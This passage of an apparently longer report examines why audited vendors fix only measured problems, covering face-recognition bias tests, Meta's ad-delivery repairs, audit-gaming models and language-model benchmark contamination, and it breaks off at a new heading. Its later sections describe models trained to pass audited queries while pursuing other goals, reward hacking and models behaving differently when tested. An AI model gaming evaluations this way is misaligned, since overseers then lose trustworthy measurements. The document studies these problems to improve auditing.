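
NIST's preferred measure of disparity divides the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so that 1 means parity. Suppose three groups have a false match rate of 1 in a million and a fourth has 16 in a million. The geometric mean is 2 in a million, and the ratio is 8. An algorithm with ten times as many false matches in every group would have the same ratio. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST had a similar concern, that a ratio can make a very accurate algorithm look worse than one that serves every group badly. Clarifai's narrow age gap could mislead a reader in the same way.

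Overall accuracy has improved greatly since the 2019 study. Slides by Patrick Grother of NIST describe "broad durable gains" and show how often one vendor's algorithms, delivered between 2017 and 2026, failed to match two pictures of the same person. These failure rates are measured with the overall false match rate fixed at one in a million. A vendor can improve a lot on this measure without changing how its false matches are spread across groups.

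Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the leading vendors in the one-to-one test had changed but differences between demographic groups remained. Sharper photographs alone would not remove these differences because, according to NIST, false positives come mainly from real similarities between faces and occur even in pristine images.

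Some vendors have done much better than others. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* describes a 2022 NIST result in which Idemia's algorithm had nearly identical false match rates across groups. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) also says it is in the top tier for fairness in false positives in NIST's latest one-to-many test. Both accounts come from the company's own announcements, but they refer to NIST's measurements and suggest that an algorithm can be accurate without wide disparities between groups.

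### Meta's housing advertisements

Repairs can also stop at a legally required metric, as happened with housing ads on Facebook. Outside researchers had shown that Facebook's algorithms could skew an ad's audience by race and gender even when the advertiser had chosen neutral targeting. In June 2022 the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, for discrimination in housing advertising. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled and paid a $115,054 penalty (Reuters, 2022). According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, the settlement required Meta to develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to even out who sees housing ads. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the two sides had agreed on numerical targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026.

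The VRS compares two sets of proportions. One is each group's share of the views that a particular advertisement receives. The other is the group's share of all advertising views, over the previous 30 days, among people whom the advertiser's targeting would allow to see it. The settlement's "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible views, but men receive 40% of the actual views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. This is the fraction of views that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible split. To reduce the variance, the VRS raises or lowers the bids that Meta places on the advertiser's behalf in the auction for each view. Of the housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, 81% had to have a variance of 10% or less by race, and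 91.7% had to meet the same limit by gender.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system using only the tools available to an ordinary advertiser. They ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which turns the VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing advertisements, so the team used advertisements for other things, including a hair product, golf, university courses and insurance. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender, and spent $20 on each advertisement over 24 hours.

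The VRS worked by the settlement's measure. Without it, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs where race was measured; with it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender had less room to fall, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the VRS.

The team could not see Meta's figures for each group's share of the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the VRS on. This meant those advertisements were bound to look fairly close to the target. But the improvement is probably real, because a separate estimate, based on how many people in each group Meta could link to an account, gave nearly the same shares.

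The settlement's measure leaves out how many people see an advertisement and what it costs to reach them. With the VRS on, the advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Because the budget was fixed, these figures largely reflect the same effect. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down because it narrows a disparity without giving the underserved group anything more. Guidehouse, the firm that checks Meta's compliance, receives no cost figures, so it could not have detected the increase in cost.

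The targets would allow still weaker repairs. They count views rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. They also give every advertisement the same weight, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the largest 19% of advertisements. Imana and colleagues calculated from about 33,000 political advertisements that this would leave 79% of all views outside the system. They did not find that Meta had done this.

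The loss of reach was avoidable, at least in these tests. When the team split the same $20 equally among separate campaigns for four groups defined by race and gender, they generally reached more people in every group than with the VRS. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, so they could not do this themselves, but Meta already estimates race for the VRS and could split the budget for them.

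Meta also chose to extend the VRS to job and credit advertisements, which had no targets in the settlement. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement under each label. The audience was 43–44% Black when the advertisement was declared as housing, close to the eligible share. It was 55–60% Black when the advertisement was declared as employment or credit, and 60–65% with no declaration. Variance stayed above 10% for both voluntary categories. The test used only one advertisement and three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the runs differed in little besides the declared category, which makes this stronger evidence of a narrow repair than the CelebSET age scores.

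## Why a company repairs only what is tested

In the CelebSET tests, the same two products had near-equal accuracy on gender but 29-point gaps on age. A company could produce that pattern by acting in bad faith or by responding sensibly to pressure on a single task.

### One audit, two tasks

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which considers a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Such pay may make teachers work harder, but it may also lead them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and spend less time on creative thinking and writing. In the model, the worker adds effort to each task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra burden.

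The same reasoning applies to a vendor. Suppose a company sells a product that guesses both gender and age from a photograph. It puts g units of work into gender and a units into age, at a total cost of

cost = ½g² + ½a² + ½ga

The last term represents the engineers, computers and money that the two tasks share, so doing more of one makes the other more expensive. The next unit of gender work costs g + ½a, and the next unit of age work costs a + ½g. If customer demand makes a unit of either worth 6, the company does 4 units of each, because the next unit of either then costs 4 + 2 = 6.

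Now an outside audit exposes the product's errors on gender. Bad publicity makes each unit of gender work worth 9 to the company, while age work is still worth 6. The company therefore does 8 units of gender work and 2 of age work (8 + 1 = 9, and 2 + 4 = 6). Age work has halved, even though accurate age estimates are worth as much to the company as before.

Age work falls only because the tasks share resources. If each task had its own team and budget, the last term would disappear, and the audit would raise gender work from 6 units to 9 and leave age work at 6. Age estimates would not get worse, but the company would still repair only gender estimates. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend putting employees' easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another.

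Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even when good measures of some tasks exist. This would suggest putting less pressure on vendors over any single score. But the result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without extra pay, and the high error rates in the first Gender Shades test give reason to doubt that vendors would do the same without outside pressure.

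### When a repair spreads

So far, each unit of work has helped only one task, but some real repairs could help both. New photographs of darker-skinned women, labeled with gender and age, could improve both gender and age classification. Adjusting the gender classifier's final decision rule would improve only gender classification.

Let s be the spillover, the amount by which each unit of gender work improves age estimates without extra work on age. The result on age is then a + s × g. The table uses the amounts of work from the example above, so it assumes that the company ignores the spillover when it plans.

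| Spillover (s) | Age result before the audit | Age result after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 8 |

The turning point is a spillover of 0.5 because each extra unit of gender work at this company displaces half a unit of age work. Above that level the audit also improves age estimates, while below it customers who need those estimates are worse off after the audit. A company that accounted for the spillover would do more gender work from the start, but the turning point would be the same.

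Even with a spillover of 0.75, the age result improves by only 1 unit while the gender result improves by 4. A company that had improved its whole product could therefore appear in a re-audit to have made only a narrow repair.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the 1991 model to AI benchmarks. In this version, an AI lab chooses among training activities, and a matrix records how much rewarding one task raises performance on each of the others. In the example above, the matrix entry linking gender and age would be positive only if the spillover exceeded 0.5. The team estimated how easily a lab could improve each test item by itself, but did not estimate the links between tasks from real AI models. The facial analysis audits did not measure spillover either. Doing so would have required scores on both tasks before and after a known repair.

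*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same economics. It treats the AI system as the worker, trained on a score that covers only some aspects of quality, and argues that neglect of the others is a "structural inevitability". It also argues that the share of quality covered by tests will fall towards zero as AI systems gain more tools, because the combinations of tools multiply faster than people can write tests for them. The model does imply uneven effort, but this need not make the untested tasks worse, as the last row of the table shows.

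### Stopping at the visible requirement

In the two-task example, every unit of repair earns a reward. Many vendors instead try to avoid a penalty, which a regulator can impose only with evidence of harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that chooses how open its product is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. A business customer buys the product only if its openness meets a fixed minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it.

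Openness beyond the required minimum costs the vendor money and makes penalties more likely, so the vendor provides only the minimum. A customer that would find it expensive to switch products gains little from discovering faults, so it monitors little. The vendor then has less to fear and makes fewer repairs. Burnat and Davidson call this outcome "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

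In one worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and society would be best off if the vendor reduced it to zero. When switching is expensive and no independent auditor has access, the vendor reduces it only to 37%. Cheaper switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero. With these numbers, the audit rights would be enough even without cheaper switching.

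The sizes of these effects depend on values that Burnat and Davidson chose for illustration. In the model, an audit that the vendor cannot control leads to more repair, and this direction is more informative than the sizes because it comes from the model's structure. However, the model treats repair as a single quantity, so it explains why a vendor might repair too little overall but not why it would fix problems with gender and neglect those with age.

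### Misreporting over repeated audits

An audit also covers a particular period. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, the largest online platforms must publish reports every six months. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this kind of repeated reporting.

The simulation has 12 rounds. In each one, a true rate drifts slightly at random, and the company reports a rate, m, based on n cases. A higher rate makes the company look better. The auditor checks some of the rounds and learns the true rate in those. Both sides fix their complete plans before the first round, although a plan can include responses to what happens later. The auditor flags a report if the gap between the reported and true rates is larger than

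tolerance + z × √(m(1 − m)/n)

The square root measures how far chance alone tends to move a rate based on n cases. Burnat and Davidson set z at 1.96, so that an honest report would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time.

Suppose the company reports a rate of 0.50 when the true rate is 0.45, and the tolerance is zero. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.016 and the acceptance band is 0.031, so the auditor flags the 0.05 misreport. With 100 cases, the standard error is 0.05 and the band is 0.098, so the same misreport passes.

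The rule can therefore fail in two ways. In a coverage failure, the company misreports only in rounds that the auditor does not check. In a granularity failure, the auditor may check every round, but the company bases its reports on so few cases that the gap falls within the band. The table shows when the auditor first catches a misreport of 0.05 under three audit plans.

| Company's reports | Audit every third round | Same, with a minimum of 500 cases | Fewer audits at first, more after a suspicious gap |
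|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in every round | Round 3 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
| Honest only in the rounds it knows the auditor will check | Never | Never | Never |
| Wrong in every round, based on 100 cases | Never | Round 3 | Never |

Requiring a minimum number of cases solves the problem of weak evidence, but the auditor would also flag an honest company that had only 100 cases. Under the escalating plan, the suspicious gap in the last row triggers more audits, but the gap stays inside the wide band each time. More audits also produce more false alarms. When honest reports contained ordinary sampling noise, four audits produced at least one false alarm in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs. A stricter rule cut this to 6.5% or less but took longer to catch some misreports.

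None of these plans catches a company that knows the dates and reports honestly on them. Keeping the schedule private prevents this. Burnat and Davidson had the auditor check four rounds at random. The auditor never caught a company that knew which four, but when the company did not know and misreported in every round, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds. The auditor also caught a company that guessed the schedule and reported honestly in the guessed rounds, after an average of 2.1 rounds. Such a company avoids being caught only if it guesses all four rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

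These are simulations, not observations of firms. Burnat and Davidson wrote the reporting behaviours themselves and chose a size of misreport that the auditor would catch with 1,000 cases but not with 100. The simulated company has no profits or penalties, so the results cannot show whether misreporting would be profitable or how often real companies do it. The auditor also learns the exact truth in every round it checks, which is rarely possible in practice. But the rule is unusually generous to the company in another way, because the width of the band depends on the company's number of cases. An auditor that collected a large sample of its own could use a narrower band.

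### Misleading explanations

A company can also mislead an auditor about a system without altering the system or its reported results. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied companies that must explain the decisions of a model too complex for people to follow. A common way to explain such a model is to fit a short list of if-then rules that imitates it. Many lists can imitate the model reasonably well, and some make it look fairer than it is. The team defines fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values.

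The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable answer. On American census data, where the model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, the difference between men and women was 0.13. They found a rule list that matched 90.8% of the model's decisions but reduced the difference to 0.058. On records of Florida defendants, the difference between racial groups was 0.17 for the model and 0.080 for the rule list.

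The Florida list matched only 74.8% of the decisions, so an auditor who compared the two would find a disagreement in about one case in four. Even a high match rate can be misleading. If a model refuses 80% of applicants, a rule that refuses everyone matches 80% of its decisions and treats all groups the same.

Explanations of individual decisions are harder to check. The team took 2,634 women in the census data whom the model had put in the lower income group, and for each one found a rule list that gave the same answer and had no measurable unfairness among similar people. In a follow-up study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), misleading explanations also worked for people outside the original group and carried over to other models. The team concluded that fairwashing will be hard to detect in practice.

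### Models that change after the audit

An auditor can avoid relying on explanations by testing the decisions directly, but the company could still replace the model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) works out what an auditor could guarantee even then. It assumes that the auditor knows the general type of model, such as a linear formula, and the population it will be used on. It also assumes that the company must keep giving the same answers to the audited queries, since the auditor could repeat them. An audit is "manipulation-proof" if the auditor's estimate of unfairness is nearly correct for every model of that type that gives those answers.

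An audit is much more demanding if its result must hold even after the company changes answers the auditor didn't check. Suppose a group contains 1,000 equally common kinds of applicant, and the model can treat each kind separately. A modest random sample gives a good estimate of the share that the model accepts, and the auditor would not need a larger one if there were a million kinds. But if the model refuses all 1,000 kinds and the auditor checks 400 of them, the company could later accept the other 600 without changing a single audited answer, raising the acceptance rate from zero to 60%.

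A few well-chosen queries can be enough for a simpler model, such as a linear formula with few inputs, because each answer restricts what the others can be. Yan and Zhang describe the best possible fixed strategy for choosing queries, but they show that even estimating how many queries it needs is computationally intractable, so they propose a more practical method with similar guarantees.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries gives a stronger guarantee than random sampling. The auditor cannot infer anything about the model's other answers from the ones it has seen. If the auditor queries 10% of each of two groups and the company keeps those answers unchanged, the difference in the groups' acceptance rates could later fall anywhere in a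 range 1.8 wide, when the widest possible range is 2 (from −1 to 1). The same is true if the auditor does not know what type of model the company uses.

Random sampling still gives a good estimate of the model on the day of the audit, but the theorem concerns what the company can do next. Godinot and colleagues add that a company with a flexible model would not even have to lie. It could train the model to give the expected answers on the audited items while pursuing any goal it liked on all other inputs. This would be the extreme case of a narrow repair, because the repair would not carry over to any untested input.

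The team also ran experiments with four families of models on data about students, defendants and incomes. More flexible models were generally harder to audit. A company that deliberately chose the version hardest to audit would usually have lost less than 1% in accuracy. But at least on the two larger datasets, the versions that did best on new data were mostly easy to audit, so a company that only wanted an accurate model would usually have ended up with an auditable one. The experiments used small tables of data and did not test image or language models.

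The assumption that audited answers stay fixed may not hold even in real systems. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a study of polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the platform changed its algorithm without notice. Such a change can spoil a study even if nobody intended it to.

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates that a vendor's claims are true. More access would help detect some kinds of manipulation but not others. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), an auditor with the code and training data could detect that a company had edited a model's internal values by hand. But if the company had trained many models and shown the auditor only the one that looked best, even retraining that model from the same code and data would not reveal the selection. To detect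 it, the auditor would need to check the code and data against a selection procedure that the company had registered in advance.

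## Thresholds and settings that differ between the test and real use

An audit can measure something different from what customers use, even if the company neither alters nor hides its model, because the auditor and the customer may have set different thresholds.

Lowering a threshold reduces missed matches but increases false positives, and the size of the effect on each group depends on how that group's scores are distributed. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 40 for group A and 45 for group B. At a threshold of 60, the system wrongly matches 2.3% of group A's pairs and 6.7% of group B's. At 90, both rates are below 1 in 250,000. An auditor who tested 1,000 pairs from each group at 90 would almost certainly find no false positives and might call the system fair, although group B's rate would still be about 12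 times group A's. If a police force used the same software at 60, the groups' false positive rates would differ by more than 4 percentage points.

### IBM and Amazon

IBM got an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women by counting only the answers in which the product's confidence was above 99%. In the 2018 re-audit, the auditors counted every answer, taking whichever of the two labels scored higher, and got an error rate of 16.97% for the same group.

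Leaving out uncertain answers can sharply lower an error rate without any change to the classifier. Suppose a product misclassifies 17 of 100 women, and 25 of its answers, including 14 of the wrong ones, fall below the confidence threshold. Only 3 of the remaining 75 answers are wrong, an error rate of 4%. That rate applies to a customer who also discards the uncertain answers and has another way to handle those cases, but a customer who uses every answer will still get 17 wrong. Buyers therefore need to know what share of each group a test left out, especially since a product that is often wrong about a group is probably often unsure about it too.

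In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-matching software to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the faces of members of Congress. At the default threshold of 80%, it got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set a much higher threshold, and its later retest at 99% found no false matches. But the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, said in early 2019 that it did not set a threshold. Amazon's result was fair for the setting it recommended but did not apply to that customer.

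### Why a handful of errors cannot show equal treatment

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested NEC's NeoFace, the live face recognition system that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) explains that 405 test subjects walked among the crowds at five police deployments in 2022. NPL then ran the footage against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, roughly 20 times as large as any the police had used. NPL chose this size to produce enough errors to compare groups.

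The table gives the share of walks on which the system recognised a subject on the watchlist, and the number of subjects it wrongly matched to someone else in about 4,000 walks. The counts are cumulative, so a person wrongly matched at a threshold of 0.62 is counted again at 0.60.

| Threshold | Recognised | Asian people wrongly matched | Black people wrongly matched | White people wrongly matched |
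|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The absence of errors at a threshold of 0.64 does not rule out demographic bias, although the trade publication ID Tech concluded that this threshold "completely eliminated" the possibility. If an auditor sees no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the usual 95% limit. Black subjects made about 1,160 of the walks, so their true error rate could have been as high as 0.26%. White subjects made about 1,800, which gives a limit of 0.17%. One group's rate could have been ten times the other's and the test could still have produced no errors. The real limits are higher because the walks were not independent. Each person made about ten, and some faces are more prone to false matches than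 others.

A few errors are hardly more informative than none. Suppose false positives are twice as common in one of two equally large groups, and a test finds six in total. The difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all six came from one group, so the test would miss it about 91% of the time. With 60 false positives, the test would still miss it about a third of the time.

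NPL counted a system as fair if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, which made it easier for a system to pass in a small test than in a large one. Mansfield therefore judged false positives to be fair at thresholds of 0.60 and above. But none of the six people wrongly matched at 0.60 was White, although White subjects made 45% of the walks. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of that would have been about 0.55⁶, or 3%. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it cannot prove a disparity, but it is not evidence of equal treatment either. At a threshold of 0.56, the system wrongly matched 33 people, and the excess among Black subjects was statistically significant.

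NPL applied the same rule to missed recognitions. With slightly looser face-detection settings, the system recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and the other groups on about 90%. A gap that large would arise by chance 5.1% of the time, just over NPL's 5% limit, so NPL classed recognition as fair too.

A better argument for a high threshold is that it produces few false alerts for anyone. Mansfield estimated that at 0.60, with a more typical watchlist of 10,000 people, the system would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000, and recommended that police not go below 0.60 where possible. The false alert rate in real deployments can be lower still. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match. That is reassuring for passengers, but a single error can't show whether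 the risk is the same for every group.

### The Police National Database

UK police forces search about 19 million custody photographs in the shared Police National Database for faces from security cameras, phones and doorbells. They make about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned NPL to test the search software, which is made by the German company Cognitec.

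The next table comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025. The second column gives the percentage of searches that missed a person who was in the test database. The other columns give each group's false positive rate, the percentage of searches for people not in the database that still returned somebody.

| Threshold | Missed, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
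|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.2 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software looks fair on false positives, but it missed 17% of the matches for Black men and only 1% of those for Asian men. At 0.80, the miss rates are nearly equal, but the false positive rate for Black women is almost 100 times that for White women. The disparity is not in doubt, but the ratio is very uncertain, because the 0.1% rate for White women represents about one search, and one more false positive in that group would have halved the ratio. At 0.70, the ratio is only about 5, but the gap between the two rates has grown to 57 percentage points.

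The Home Office has not disclosed which threshold police searches use. It did say that, at the setting police use, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, that rate suggests a threshold of roughly 0.80 or lower, where at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else. The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

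Even the right row would not give the error rate in real use, because NPL's test database held only about 180,000 photographs and the national one is about 100 times as large. As long as false positives are rare, their rate rises roughly in proportion to the size of the database, so the overall rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 could rise to roughly 20%. This estimate is rough because the test database had equal numbers of people from each group and the real one does not. The test photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras.

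### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to the council's own documents. NPL's test had led to a quick fix that needed no new software. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

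At 25,000 searches a month, the fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead. The police argue that the two kinds of error have very different consequences. An officer can look at a wrong face and reject it in minutes, but a face that never appears on the list may belong to a rapist whom nobody identifies. The council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said it had restored the old threshold "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". The test results are compatible with this argument, because true matches tend to score lower when the picture is poor. A threshold that loses 8% of true matches on good photographs could lose many more on blurred ones.

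However, many of the leads that disappeared in 2024 must have been wrong, because at 0.70 about a third of NPL's searches for people who were not in the database returned somebody. The published figures do not separate wrong leads from correct ones. Forces could have done so by taking a sample of the searches that stopped returning anyone, rerunning them at the old threshold, and counting how many in each group led to a confirmed identification and how many pointed to the wrong person.

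A wrong lead puts people whose photographs are in the database at risk, because they can become suspects. NPL estimated who would be wrongly matched if the people police searched for had the same ethnic mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black people would make up about 10% of those searched for and 25% of the wrong faces at the top of the list, while White people would make up over 80% of those searched for and 43% of the wrong faces. The equal mix of the test database also affects these exact shares.

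The police case also depends on officers catching the errors. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence, and that some did too little checking before acting on one (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). The inspectors found heavy reliance on matches in only a small number of cases, but their report weakens the claim that human review makes a low threshold safe.

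Outsiders could not assess any of this at the time. According to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and the Home Office had NPL's final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

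### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every true match scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale and no false match scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gave perfect results for every group.

Outside that range, differences reappeared. When NPL lowered the threshold until 2% of searches for people not in the database returned a match, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. That difference was not statistically significant, and it is proportionally far smaller than the difference for Cognitec's software at a similar overall rate. The replacement is probably a real improvement. But NPL found the perfect range on the same photographs of 401 people that it used to measure the errors. With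 poorer pictures, true matches could score below the range, and with a database 100 times as large, false matches could score above it.

The Home Office correctly states in its summary that police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias", without mentioning that this is true only at certain settings.

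The Home Office planned to test the replacement in early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. The inspectors' report of November 2026 still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that police were still using the old software when the inspectors did their work. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government announced on 4 November that it would legislate for police use of face recognition and create an independent body to monitor it and enforce standards. The government had not published the threshold that forces were using.

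### What an audit must record about settings

Readers can apply an audit result to real use only if they can match the test conditions to the real ones, so the auditor must record the exact threshold or state that there was none. When NPL tested the Metropolitan Police's searches of stored photographs in 2022, it used no threshold, and neither did the police. The right person came first every time, and NPL called the system fair. But the perfect score covered only searches for people who were in the database. Without a threshold, the software also returns a list of faces when the person is not in the database.

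Auditors should also record the size and make-up of the database, the quality of the pictures, the length of the list that officers see, how they counted missing answers, and the software version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the police were using version 5.5 when Cognitec already sold 5.9, so NPL's figures describe the police's system better than the vendor's current product. Minor settings can also change a result. When a replacement camera in Cardiff produced poor recognition in the 2022 test, NPL relaxed the face-detection settings and ran the footage again, which restored the earlier accuracy. Mansfield reported both the change and the reason for it.

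Since customers can change a threshold after the audit, auditors should publish results for the whole range that customers might use, including both the number and rate of errors in each group. NPL tested Cognitec's software at five thresholds. In its later test of a live system from the vendor Corsight, it assessed fairness at three, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. The customer then has to keep a dated log of its settings and let the auditor see it. With such a log, an outside reader could have found which rows of NPL's table applied before September 2024, during the month of the higher threshold, and afterwards.

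## Public benchmarks and the tuning of language models to them

An auditor can record every setting and still get a misleading score if the model's training data included the test. Developers train large language models on text and code from much of the public web, which also contains many of the benchmarks used to compare them. Every vendor can therefore study a public benchmark in advance, or train on it without noticing. A model's score can rise in four ways without an equal improvement in everyday use.

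| Process | What the vendor does | What a fresh test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Trains on the test items or close copies, perhaps by accident | Lower scores on new items of the same type |
| Training on the test task | Trains on other items of the same type | Similar scores on new items of that type, but less improvement on other tasks |
| Selective submission | Tests many versions privately and publishes the best score | A lower score when people test the same version again |
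| Special version | Enters a version that customers do not get | A lower score for the released version |

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently while it lasts, which is a separate problem.

### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for text that matches the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that a search for exact matches misses paraphrased items and datasets derived from a benchmark. Some developers therefore compare meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders can't run such a check on a model whose training data is secret, so they have to question the model itself.

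OpenAI did this to models from three companies before it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it had published in August 2024. Each of the 500 problems comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It passes if its change satisfies hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision, one of which is that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct fix that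 used another name would fail.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, taken from the Django project, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the information would not help it fix a new bug.

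To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description word for word. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked hints, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

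OpenAI's results do not show how many points the models gained from contamination. But the models had little room left to improve through programming skill alone. If 82 of the 500 problems reject correct solutions, a programmer who solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. To score higher than 84%, a model would need to know or guess details that the problem descriptions leave out.

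OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but it later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Broken tasks could account for at most 30 of those 57 points, even if models had failed all of them at first and later passed them all. At least 27 points therefore came from tasks with no known flaw, which is a large improvement unless contamination was much more common than the probe suggested.

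### Training on the test task

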